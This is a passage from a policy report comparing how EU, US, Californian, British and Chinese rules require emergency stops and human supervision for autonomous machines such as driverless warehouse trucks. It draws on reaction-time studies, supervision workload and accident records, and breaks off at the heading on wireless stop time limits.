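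EASA's approach avoids the dispute in machinery law over whether a frozen model is "self-evolving". The proposal builds on a 2024 concept paper that covers models that developers train in advance and then freeze. The classification does not matter under this approach, because the assurance work is meant to show that what the model has learned is reliable.

Aviation also makes up for the absence of Article 26 better than machinery does. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the AI Omnibus extended the duty to take the AI requirements into account to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, including those that let the Commission make rules on aircrew, flight operations and air traffic controllers. The people who oversee AI in aviation are often licensed, and the Commission can change what they must learn, but machinery law gives it no comparable power over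 a warehouse supervisor.

### Lifts and other Section A products

For products that stayed in Section A, delegated acts can instead limit the AI Act's requirements. Those requirements apply in full from 2 August 2028, and the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of them it can limit because the product law already gives equal or better protection. The limits may not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this period by three more, so an act adopted on the last permitted day might not enter into force until February 2028, six months before the requirements apply.

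If the Commission is late here, lift makers face duplicated duties, but passengers keep the AI Act's protection. If the machinery act is late, however, the manufacturer avoids the new duties and people near the truck go without that protection.

The limits could extend to human oversight, because Article 14 is among the provisions the Commission may restrict. For example, a lift might use a camera to detect people in the doorway and keep the doors from closing on them. EU lift law requires a two-way link between the car and a rescue service so that trapped passengers can call for help. The link does not let anyone monitor or correct the door detector, so it alone would be a poor reason to limit Article 14. However, an existing requirement to protect people from closing doors might justify limiting some risk management duties.

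The Commission may not use this power to limit Article 26, so the organisation operating the lift will have to assign someone to oversee the detector if it is high-risk. The detector probably will be high-risk, even if its maker froze it before sale, because EU lift law requires outside assessment of every lift. The same frozen detector on a truck might be neither high-risk nor subject to any oversight requirement. Even lifts in the same building can fall under different laws, since those that travel at no more than 0.15 metres per second generally fall under machinery law.

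### Medical devices

Medical devices nearly followed machinery into Section B. In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the EU's two regulations on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics to make them the main framework for AI in those products, according to Taylor Wessing. Parliament tried to make the move sooner through the AI Omnibus. Medical Device Network reports that Parliament voted for the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, and quotes a commentator who expected a "disorderly transition" before any benefits appeared. The Council wanted the AI Act to keep applying alongside device law, and its position prevailed in May, according to the industry association MedTech Europe.

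Devices therefore remain in Section A, and the proposed revision is now the main way to move them. In spring 2026, the Council of the EU reported that Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the vote would take place in December instead. Parliament's public health committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a final text.

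Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, considers the choice of section less important than the dispute suggests. It expects developers to face the same requirements under either the AI Act or device law, with a single integrated assessment in both cases. This is broadly right for manufacturers if all the requirements are carried over into device law. But Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that the Commission would update the device requirements "taking into account" the AI Act, a phrase closer to the aviation wording than to the machinery mandate.

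Team-NB's point also concerns developers, not hospitals. If devices stay in Section A, then from August 2028 a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system to guide a surgical robot will have to assign competent people to oversee the system. If devices move to Section B on the same terms as machinery, the AI Act will no longer impose that duty for the robot, and legislators will have to put it somewhere else to keep it.

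## What the United States, the United Kingdom and China require

In the United States, a company can sell the warehouse truck without declaring that its emergency stop works, because federal law sets no essential requirements that industrial machines must meet before sale. The country relies instead on employers' duties, voluntary standards and the threat of lawsuits.

Relying on employers and voluntary standards is faster and more flexible than the EU approach. EU rules for driverless machines will take effect almost six years after the Commission's draft. In that time, an American industry association replaced its whole robot safety standard without waiting for a legislature. Employers also know details of their sites that a manufacturer can't, such as which ramp gets wet and where people cut across the aisle. Liability gives manufacturers a reason to follow well-known standards. Workers'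 compensation law generally prevents injured employees from suing their employer, so they tend to sue the maker of the machine, and a maker that ignored such a standard will struggle to defend its design.

The main weakness is that nobody has to show a working stop before the truck is sold. A small warehouse may have no one who can test a safety circuit, so the stop may first be tested in an emergency, with any lawsuit coming later. The EU is less different than it seems, because most manufacturers there assess their own machines. However, an authority there can demand their technical file even if nobody has been hurt.

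### Federal workplace law in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal workplace safety law. It has no standard specifically for robots, according to OSHA's *Robotics*, its web page on the subject. Three general duties of employers cover most of the ground:

- **Guarding.** Under rule 1910.212, employers must protect people from the hazards of machines, for example with barriers or sensors. Control Design, a trade magazine, reported in 2016 that this rule covers about 90% of machine guarding and that OSHA treats robots as machines. The rule contains no general requirement for an emergency stop, although some rules for particular machines, such as rubber mills, do prescribe stopping devices.
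- **Energy isolation.** Under rule 1910.147, known as lockout/tagout, workers who service a machine must first disconnect it from its energy sources and secure it against reconnection. A push button does not count as an isolating device.
- **The general duty clause.** Employers must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA uses this clause where no specific rule fits.

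The general duty clause can give a voluntary standard legal weight. If an industry standard describes a hazard and a way to control it, an employer can hardly claim that nobody recognised the danger or that nothing could be done about it.

OSHA can issue a citation only if a rule or the general duty clause applies, the employer has violated it, and an employee is exposed to the hazard. It cannot act against a truck with bad brakes in a showroom, because the truck exposes no employee to the hazard.

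According to OSHA figures presented to the robot industry, lockout/tagout led to 1,878 citations in the 2021 financial year and general machine guarding led to 1,279. From 2020 to 2022, only two citations under the general duty clause referred to robot industry standards, and both followed deaths. One worker was in the path of an automated machine, and a robot pinned the other against a guardrail. The two citations suggest that OSHA seldom refers to voluntary standards under this clause until someone has died, though it may have dealt with other robot cases under its guarding and lockout rules.

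OSHA's manual for inspectors advises employers to require compliance with the robot standard in the purchase contract and to verify it before the robot first starts work. It also advises them to test periodically how well the robot stops and to check that nobody has changed its safety settings. These steps would catch many faulty stops, but the manual is guidance, so an employer that skips the test does not break a specific rule. However, *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a note by the law firm Orr & Reno, warns that OSHA may use the manual to support a citation.

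One accident in the manual shows why energy isolation matters as much as a stop button. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. With the reflector clean, the sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

### American standards on emergency stops

The main US robot standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06, from the Association for Advancing Automation. The 2025 edition came out on 29 October 2025 and replaced the 2012 edition, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Its first two parts reproduce the international standard ISO 10218:2025 in full, and a third covers users. iTeh Standards' *Robotics* lists requirements in the international standard for emergency stops, normal stops and protective stops, which a safeguard triggers. The standard also sets requirements for the performance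 of safety functions and for detecting their failures.

A robot maker can therefore design one stop for both markets. The Slovak edition of the same text, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), has a table matching the EU's emergency stop requirement to three of the standard's clauses. The maker must meet that requirement in the EU whichever standard it uses, but it has to follow the clauses in the United States only if a contract or another rule requires it.

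Enforcement has not kept pace with the standard. OSHA's web page and manual both still refer to the 2012 edition.

NFPA 79, the National Fire Protection Association's electrical standard for industrial machinery, is more specific about what happens to the machine's power. Manufacturing AUTOMATION quotes the 2015 edition, whose rules on overriding other functions, removing power quickly and resetting closely resemble the European ones. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) says NFPA 79 also rules out category 2 for emergency stops. The latest edition is from 2024.

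Neither standard fits the warehouse truck well. R15.06 mainly covers robot arms and the cells they work in. In revisions for the 2024 edition, NFPA (2022) defines industrial machinery as machines that process material, for example by cutting or forming it, along with associated equipment that moves material. A conveyor feeding a press would count, but a truck that only carries pallets around a warehouse probably would not. Its maker would look to separate standards for mobile robots and driverless trucks, which are also voluntary.

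### California's operator rule

States may run their own workplace safety programmes if these are at least as effective as OSHA's, and their rules may be stricter. California has a strict rule for farms. Since 1977, section 3441(b) of its safety orders has required self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", so an emergency stop button or a supervisor at a screen does not satisfy the rule.

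According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop people jumping off moving machines, both of which had killed and injured field workers. Its drafters did not have robots in mind. Under a narrow exception described in Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Board Staff Review* (2019), the operator may work away from the usual position if they are within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls, with nothing to climb over, and the machine goes no faster than 2 miles per hour (0.9 metres per second).

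Manufacturers have twice petitioned the Standards Board, which writes the state's safety rules, to change the rule. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers brought the first petition, which the Board denied in 2019. The Board noted in its decision that Cal/OSHA, which enforces the rules, had recommended denial because there was too little data to establish a solid safety record.

Monarch Tractor, which makes an electric tractor that can run without a driver, filed the second petition in December 2021. It called the rule outdated and ambiguous, and asked for an exception under conditions taken from a trial that Cal/OSHA had authorised. According to the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision* (2022), Cal/OSHA replied that the rule was clear and covered self-driving tractors even though it did not mention them. The Board rejected the petition by four votes to three on 16 June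 2022 (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022).

According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, board members accepted that the tractors might reduce emissions and make work safer, but several also criticised the year-long trial for leaving out farmworker unions. The complaint was reasonable, because people who work on foot near a tractor are likely to notice near misses that its manufacturer does not record.

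The dispute over evidence is harder to resolve. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* reports that the Board's chair doubted whether anyone had safety records for such machines working around people. Some speakers wanted data from other states, where the software company Agtonomy says it operates freely. The Board's executive officer thought such data would be inconclusive because Californian farming differs from the row crops of the Midwest, and another member expected companies to under-report incidents. California had no data of its own because it prohibited the machines. A rule can last a long time without anyone showing that it is right if it requires local evidence but prevents most of the use that would produce it.

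The rule's original purpose, preventing falls from tractors, does not apply to a tractor that has no driver. The remaining argument for requiring an operator is that someone must protect people nearby. This argument is strongest in orchards and vineyards, where plants hide people from sensors.

Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles in August 2024, and the Board then set up an advisory committee, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*. A 2024 Cal/OSHA memo allows driverless tractors only if no workers are in the danger zone, which in practice means empty fields. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* still listed the committee's project as pending in May 2026.

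The requirement for human direction still applied at the end of August 2026. *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) describes machines that treat vines with ultraviolet lamps instead of spray. If the requirement keeps such machines out of vineyards, it may leave workers exposed to more pesticide. But the ultraviolet light is also a hazard to people nearby, as it is with the strawberry robot.

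California has kept the operator rule for almost fifty years, but the 2022 vote was close and the agency that enforces it no longer fully defends it. If the Board adopts the condition in the memo, California will require an area with no people in it instead of a person at the controls. That would resemble the EU's enclosed zones more than any form of human control.

### Great Britain and Northern Ireland

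From 20 January 2027, the United Kingdom will have two sets of machinery law. Great Britain will keep the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which implemented the EU Directive, even after the EU repeals that Directive. In Northern Ireland, the EU Machinery Regulation will apply directly under the Windsor Framework, the UK's agreement with the EU on trade there.

A manufacturer selling in Great Britain will be able to either follow the 2008 rules and use the UK marking, or meet the EU Machinery Regulation and use the CE marking. In the second case, the UK Government's *The Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.) and the EU Machinery Regulation* (2026) treats the British requirements as met. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.)* (2026) explains that without this change, machines built to the new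 EU rules would have faced a "regulatory cliff edge" in January.

Both routes require an emergency stop, with much the same exceptions. They differ on autonomy because the Directive behind the 2008 rules has no provisions on remote supervisors or self-evolving behaviour. In March 2027, a manufacturer could therefore sell a truck with a self-learning system for detecting people under the older rules in Great Britain, normally without an outside assessment of that system, but could not do so in Northern Ireland. Few manufacturers may want to use this gap, since most also sell to the EU.

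The UK government has promised measures similar to the EU's when parliamentary time allows, but has given no date. In a 2025 call for evidence, 43 of 48 respondents wanted Great Britain to take a similar approach to the EU, and the two opponents wanted stricter rules, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the call for evidence on machinery safety legislation* (2026). IPAF's *UK Moves to Support Transition to New EU Machinery Regulation* reports that industry is still waiting to learn how closely the measures will match the EU's.

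In Northern Ireland, the Health and Safety Executive for Northern Ireland will enforce the Regulation for machines used at work, and district councils will enforce it for other machines. The EU's future AI requirements for machinery will also apply there, but not in Great Britain. The EU believes that the AI Act itself should apply in Northern Ireland, and the UK has not decided, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). A truck maker in Belfast may therefore have to use the AI Act's definition of high-risk AI to determine which machinery rules apply, even if the Act has no other force there. The UK government expects few machines to meet that definition at present.

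### China

China's national standards are either mandatory (prefixed GB) or recommended (prefixed GB/T). The Standardisation Law prohibits making, importing or selling products that fail a mandatory standard. A recommended standard binds a manufacturer only if another rule or a contract requires it, or if the manufacturer declares that it follows the standard.

| Subject | Chinese standard | International model | Status when issued |
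|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | GB 11291.1 (2011) | ISO 10218-1 | Mandatory |
| Industrial robot systems | GB 11291.2 (2013) | ISO 10218-2 | Mandatory |
| Emergency stops in general | GB/T 16754 (2021) | ISO 13850 | Recommended |
| Driverless industrial trucks | GB/T 10827.4 (2023) | ISO 3691-4 | Recommended |

The 2011 standard requires an industrial robot to have an emergency stop independent of its protective stop. On paper, China's rule for robot arms is therefore firmer than both the US rule and China's own rule for warehouse trucks. However, a standard's legal force can change between editions. China issued an earlier version of its general emergency stop standard as mandatory and later made it recommended.

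For humanoid robots, the 2023 guidelines from China's industry ministry called for new standards, but guidelines do not oblige a manufacturer to fit an emergency stop. The robot standards of 2011 and 2013 are a poor substitute because they were written for robot arms, not for machines that may fall over when they lose power.

### Who must provide a stop, and who checks it

| Place | Who must provide a stop | When someone checks it | Who checks it |
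|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Northern Ireland | The manufacturer, with exceptions | Before sale | Usually the manufacturer; a notified body for some products; authorities can check later |
| United States (federal) | No general duty on the manufacturer; the employer must control the hazards | After installation, sometimes only after an accident | The employer; OSHA if it inspects |
| California (farm machines) | The employer must station an operator at the controls | In use | Cal/OSHA |
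| Great Britain | The manufacturer, with exceptions | Before sale | Usually the manufacturer; an outside body for some products; authorities can check later |
| China | The manufacturer, where a mandatory standard requires it | The duty applies before sale | The manufacturer; market regulators can inspect |

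## Whether a human supervisor can notice and act in time

Supporters of emergency stops, remote supervision and human override expect a person to see a danger, understand it and act before anyone is hurt, while supporters of automatic protection expect that person to be too late or looking elsewhere. For many hazards, calculating how long the person has to act can settle part of the dispute.

### How much time the person has

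With the earlier figures, the warehouse truck travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to respond and stops within 1.9 metres if its own sensors trigger the brakes. If the detector misses a worker and a supervisor takes 2 seconds to notice and press stop, the truck travels another 4 metres, for a total of 5.9 metres. The supervisor's response accounts for about two thirds of this distance, and brakes that stopped the truck instantly would shorten it by only 1.3 metres.

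| Supervisor's delay | Stopping distance at 2 m/s | At 1 m/s | At 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the truck brakes by itself) | 1.9 m | 0.6 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 second | 3.9 m | 1.6 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 seconds | 5.9 m | 2.6 m | 1.2 m |
| 5 seconds | 11.9 m | 5.6 m | 2.7 m |
| 10 seconds | 21.9 m | 10.6 m | 5.2 m |

The same calculation gives the time available for a particular hazard. If the danger comes into view at a distance *d*, the person must press stop within

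(*d* − *v*² ÷ 2*a*) ÷ *v* − *t*

seconds, where *v* is the truck's speed, *a* its braking rate and *t* its response time. At 2 metres per second, this gives:

| Hazard | Distance | Time to notice, decide and press stop |
|---|---|---|
| Worker steps out at a blind corner | 1 m | None; the truck cannot stop in time even by itself |
| Worker steps out further down the aisle | 3 m | 0.5 seconds |
| Worker kneels in the aisle, unseen by the detector | 10 m | 4 seconds |
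| Flooded ramp on the truck's route | 60 m | 29 seconds |

A supervisor has plenty of time to respond to the flooded ramp or to a truck that keeps returning to a blocked aisle. When a worker steps out 3 metres ahead, there is so little time that only the truck's own sensors are likely to help. The kneeling worker is the difficult case, because only a quick supervisor would act in time. The 4 seconds begin when the worker comes into view, even if the supervisor is not looking at the screen, and a half-second video delay uses up part of them.

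Some hazards leave little time even when the truck is standing still. If its raised forks come down at 0.3 metres per second towards a worker kneeling 0.6 metres below, they reach the worker in 2 seconds.

### Reaching and pressing the stop

People can react quickly if they are expecting to. In a 1984 experiment, Sugimoto and colleagues had participants press a button that was supposed to make a robot arm rise, but the arm moved towards them instead. They hit the stop button after 0.53 seconds on average. A participant two standard deviations slower than average would have taken 1.42 seconds. With the average reaction time, the truck would stop in 3.0 metres, just short of the worker in the second row of the table. At 1.42 seconds, it would need 4.8 metres and would hit the worker.

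*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) treats the decision to stop the robot separately from the hand movement. The person may decide wrongly by missing a dangerous movement or by stopping the robot for a harmless one. A supervisor who has to justify every unnecessary stop will wait for stronger evidence and so miss more real dangers.

For the hand movement, the model uses Fitts' law, a formula for how long people take to hit a target. In its usual form it is

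movement time = *a* + *b* × log₂(2*D* ÷ *W*),

where *D* is the distance to the button, *W* is the button's width, and *a* and *b* are constants measured in experiments (this *a* has nothing to do with braking). Doubling the distance adds a fixed amount of time, and doubling the size of the button takes the same amount off again. This supports large buttons close to the hand, but it applies only within arm's reach. A picker who has to walk 6 metres to the nearest button at 1.6 metres per second needs almost 4 seconds, during which the truck travels 7.5 metres.

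In a pilot experiment, nine men used an emergency button to stop a robot arm, and the distance it moved before stopping rose in proportion to its speed. The researchers found the safety implications hard to interpret and wanted more research. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* describes a similar test with nine participants aged 20 to 30. It recorded how far the arm travelled before they stopped it and how often they failed to respond to an unexpected movement. Both measurements matter, because an average reaction time leaves out anyone who never reacted.

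These experiments are small and old, and their conditions favoured the participants, who had only one robot to watch and a stop button at hand. A supervisor who is dealing with another truck, or has been watching quiet aisles for hours, will usually be slower.

### Watching for hours and taking over

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. He had participants watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of these in the first half hour and more than a quarter afterwards. The double steps were easy to see for anyone paying attention, so the decline had little to do with eyesight. A supervisor watching a warehouse camera sees a richer scene than Mackworth's dial, but the event they are watching for is much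 rarer.

An alert removes the need to watch all the time, but the person still needs time to work out what is going on. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars and found an average time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from less than 1 second to almost 20. Drivers reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a device such as a phone.

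A supervisor who took 2.7 seconds would stop the truck in 7.3 metres, before it reached the worker kneeling 10 metres away. But unlike a driver, who is already in the right vehicle and facing the road, the supervisor may first have to find out which truck raised the alert and where it is. The truck also sends no alert about a worker it has not registered.

### Accepting wrong advice

A supervisor who does look at the picture may still accept the detector's wrong result. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms after giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% of the cases right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to less than 50%.

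The result does not transfer directly to a warehouse. A mammogram can be ambiguous even to an expert, whereas a person lying in a well-lit aisle is usually easy to recognise. But the radiologists examined one image at a time, while a supervisor may have only a few seconds to check several camera pictures marked "aisle clear". The AI Act also requires that people assigned to oversight remain aware of automation bias. A paragraph in the truck's manual is unlikely to protect a supervisor from that bias, since the radiologists were susceptible to it even after years of training.

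### One supervisor for several trucks

Much of the economic case for driverless trucks depends on one person supervising many of them. Suppose each truck raises an alert every 10 minutes on average, and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to deal with it. If the alerts come at random, queueing theory gives the average wait before the supervisor starts on a new one:

wait = *b* × *s* ÷ (2 × (1 − *b*)),

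where *b* is the share of time the supervisor is busy and *s* is the time needed per alert.

| Trucks | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2 seconds |
| 5 | 25% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 14 | 70% | 35 seconds |
| 16 | 80% | 60 seconds |

The wait for the supervisor grows much faster than the number of trucks. With ten trucks, the supervisor is free half the time, but a truck that kept moving would still travel 30 metres during the average wait. The wait also varies a lot, because two trucks that block each other may raise alerts at the same time.

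In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found a limit in a similar range when they asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness fell markedly with 16, and the researchers suggested that performance declines once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. The number of missiles is a poor guide to the number of trucks, because the limit depends on how often each machine needs help. The share of busy time is easier to apply. In the example, a 70% threshold would limit the supervisor to 14 trucks, but an alert would still wait 35 seconds on average. A workload that a person can sustain may therefore be too high for an urgent alert.

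### What happened in robot accidents

The accident closest to the warehouse example happened in 2015 at a water bottling company in Washington State. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) reports that a driverless forklift detected an object in its path, stopped and sounded an alarm. A dock coordinator came to help. Investigators believe he tried to pull a piece of plastic off the forks without pressing the emergency stop, while bending or kneeling where the sensor could not detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted by itself, and the forks came down and crushed him.

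The alert worked and a person responded to it. The manufacturer's instructions required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstacle, because otherwise the vehicle started moving again automatically. The investigators recommended that employers add this rule to their procedures, train workers and carry out spot checks. But a manufacturer can easily foresee that someone will forget to press a button on a machine that has already stopped. Under the EU's order of protective measures, the manufacturer would have to consider, before relying on instructions, a design that stays still until someone restarts it.

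Larger collections of accidents suggest that sudden movement close to a person is the usual problem. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching a national register for words such as "robot" and "driverless". In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne also mentions the first known robot death in the United States, in 1979, when a robot arm struck a worker in a car plant and kept running, and nobody found him for 30 minutes.

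*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) sorted 303 accident reports into seven patterns. Unexpected activation accounted for more than 60% of the reports, and sensor and signal failures became more frequent over time. When a robot starts suddenly, a person within reach has very little time to find the stop button, and a remote supervisor has hardly more.

Most of this evidence concerns robot arms in factories. Only 7 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study involved mobile robots. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 injury claims, of which 64 involved mobile robots. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* found a higher share, 23 of 77 severe accidents from 2015 to 2022. These sources contain almost nothing about remote supervisors.

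### How often a stop was missing or unused

Accident records include examples of most ways a stop can fail to help, but they are a poor guide to how common each one is. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, studied 369 robot injuries in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, classified the errors of people and robots in 262 reports. Some of these reports are probably also among the 303 above, since the two studies involved several of the same universities.

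| Problem with the stop | Examples in the records |
|---|---|
| Nobody used it | The 2015 forklift death; Lee and colleagues name removing debris without a proper stop as a typical accident during operation |
| It was missing | Guo and colleagues list missing emergency and protective stops among the robots' errors |
| It was hard to reach | In Ohio, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand |
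| Someone bypassed it | Guo and colleagues include workers who passed through a light curtain, a device meant to stop the robot |
| Someone used it too late | The large collections do not record the time between the danger and the stop |

These examples don't support reliable percentages, because neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues coded whether an emergency stop was present, within reach or used. The Ohio claims describe each accident in one to three sentences, and for 352 of the 1,076 claims the researchers could not tell whether the robot had power. Descriptions that omit this are unlikely to mention where the nearest emergency stop was. The study of severe accidents also calls for more detailed reports.

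Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the Korean injuries to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which someone entered a dangerous place. These figures don't show how often workers failed to use the safeguards they had, because "access to dangerous places" can cover both a worker who ignores a button within reach and one who has no button at all. Guo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by recording errors by both the worker and the robot. In their reports, the most frequent combination was a worker who had not properly isolated the robot from its power and a robot that neither detected the worker nor stopped. In these cases, the worker's mistake caused an injury because the automatic protection was missing too.

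The records also omit cases where a supervisor stopped a truck in time, because nobody files an injury claim for them. So they cannot show how often supervision works, only that people near robots are often hurt in situations that leave little time to react.

### The Commission's accident study

The European Commission has ordered a study of machinery accidents to help it decide which machines need stricter assessment before sale. Its contractor, CSIL, is combining reports from member states with EU statistics on accidents, production and employment, interviews, and questionnaires to manufacturers and notified bodies. The Commission told its machinery expert group in April 2026 that the data mainly cover accidents at work. CSIL had tried to add other accidents from a European injury database, but the database's structure was incompatible. The study may therefore miss most accidents in which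 a machine injures a member of the public, such as a child in a field.

The Commission planned to present the report at the group's next meeting, provisionally set for 22 October 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published the results.

The study is unlikely to reveal how often a stop came too late, because member states do not have to report it. The form explained in the European Commission's *Guidance to the Member States for the collection of the data* (2024) has 39 columns. They cover the type of machine, the number of defective units and the number of accidents by year and severity, but none covers emergency stops or supervision. A country could mention these, including a successful stop, only in the free-text fields on the causes of accidents and on serious close calls.

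Three features of the form limit what it can reveal about autonomous machines:

- **Disabled safeguards.** The accident counts exclude cases in which someone removed a safety measure that the manufacturer had provided. A death after a worker disabled a stop would not count. A death after a worker forgot to press it could, because foreseeable operator errors are included.
- **Learned detectors.** The guidance assigns safety systems that use machine learning the same accident code as guards on mechanical drive shafts. Anyone relying on the code alone could not tell the two apart.
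- **Timing.** The first reports cover 2019 to 2023. The next are due in 2030 and cover 2024 to 2028, so they will be the first to include trucks sold under the Machinery Regulation.

The first reports were also late. They were due by 20 July 2025, but nine member states still had not sent theirs that November, according to CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* (2025). In April 2026, members of the expert group wanted the study to separate accidents caused by poor design or assessment from those caused by misuse. CECE says the available EU data do not distinguish the two well. Separating them would be hard even with good data. In the 2015 forklift death, for example, one investigator could blame the worker for not pressing the button, while another could blame the manufacturer for the automatic restart.

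Better evidence could come from the machines' logs. From January 2027, the machines must record interventions and keep the records for five years. If a truck's log includes the supervisor's stop orders and the sensor data just before them, the manufacturer could measure how quickly supervisors respond and how often they prevent a collision. A warehouse could also set a truck's brakes to stop it short of a dummy, place the dummy in an aisle without telling the supervisor, and time the supervisor's response.

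### What supervisors can still do

Supporters of supervision can answer that most of this evidence is irrelevant, because nobody expects a supervisor to save a worker who steps out 3 metres ahead of a truck. The truck must protect that worker by itself, and the supervisor is there to handle slow or unforeseen problems, such as the flooded ramp. The experiments on reaction time measured how fast people respond to a movement they have been told to watch for, not whether they can recognise that something unusual is wrong.

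This is a good argument for supervision as an addition to automatic protection, and it fits the Regulation's rule against monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Under that rule, a manufacturer cannot design the supervisor's job around watching screens all night. So it can hardly claim in the risk assessment that the supervisor will spot the people the detector misses, because only continuous watching would make that likely.

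Alerts help most when the truck stops before it sends them. A wait of 15 or even 60 seconds then delays the work but does not let the truck run into anyone. The forklift in Washington did stop first, but it then moved again and killed the worker. Alerts help much less if the truck keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and they do not help with a danger the truck has not detected.

Lower speed gives the supervisor more time to act, whatever the cause of the danger. At 0.5 metres per second, a supervisor who takes 5 seconds to respond still stops the truck within 2.7 metres, less than half the distance that a 2-second response requires at full speed. With the worker kneeling 10 metres away, the supervisor would have almost 20 seconds to act instead of 4. However, a slower truck makes fewer deliveries.

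Limiting the number of trucks per supervisor shortens the wait for an answer but has less effect on attention. With two trucks, the supervisor in the example has nothing to do for 90% of the shift, which is close to the conditions in which Mackworth's participants began to miss signals. Regular breaks and other light work may help if the alert is hard to ignore.

A manufacturer could combine these findings in the risk assessment by assuming a cautiously slow response time, such as 30 seconds for a supervisor of ten trucks, and relying on the supervisor only for hazards that leave more time than that. The flooded ramp leaves 29 seconds, just too few, so the manufacturer would have to slow the truck on the approach or assign fewer trucks to each supervisor. The hazard to the kneeling worker leaves far too little time to rely on the supervisor, even though an attentive one might sometimes save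 the worker.

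## Whether a stop command works and leaves the machine safe

A supervisor who sees the kneeling worker 10 metres ahead of the truck and presses stop within 4 seconds has reacted in time. The worker may still be hurt if a steel rack blocks the radio signal, or if the truck's software receives the command but does not carry it out. Stopping some machines can also injure people, for example when a two-legged robot loses power and falls on someone next to it.

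A stop command only works if it reaches the machine, and people disagree about what it should do then. Some want it to cut power and stop all motion immediately, because anyone can check whether that has happened. Others want it to bring each machine to a safe state suited to it, which may mean kneeling, landing or leaving a motorway lane first.

### Getting the command to the machine

A broken wire stops a machine that has a wired stop button, but radio has no such safeguard by default. A receiver that hears nothing cannot tell whether nobody has pressed stop or the stop message got lost. Engineers solve this by letting the truck move only while it keeps receiving a valid signal:

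1. The transmitter sends a short message at regular intervals, for example every 50 milliseconds. Each message contains the truck's address, a running number and a check value calculated from the contents.
2. The receiver accepts a message only if all three are correct, so a corrupted message or a late copy of an old one does not count.
3. Each accepted message restarts a timer.
4. When someone presses the button, the transmitter sends a stop message and no longer sends valid permission to move.
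5. If the timer reaches its limit, the receiver opens the truck's stop circuit, even if the stop message never arrived.

A flat battery or a broken aerial then has the same effect as pressing the button.

Section 3.3.3 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation requires this kind of protection for remote-controlled machinery. In the European Union's consolidated text, such a machine must stop "automatically and immediately" if the driver loses control or if the machine receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or detects no validation signal within a time the manufacturer specifies. The link between an autonomous truck and its supervisor falls under a different and less precise rule, explained earlier.

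Two broader rules cover every machine. Under section 1.2.1, a failed or faulty wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Section 1.2.6 applies the same principle to power supplies and communication networks, and covers the return of a connection as well as its loss. For example, if the truck stops in a radio dead spot and drives off when the signal returns, it could endanger a technician who has walked over to check it. The safest design keeps the truck still until someone resets it.

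Section 3.3 also requires each remote control unit to identify clearly which machine it controls, and each machine to respond only to the units intended for it. Otherwise, an operator could stop truck 12 by mistake while truck 21 kept driving towards a worker.

### Choosing the time limit

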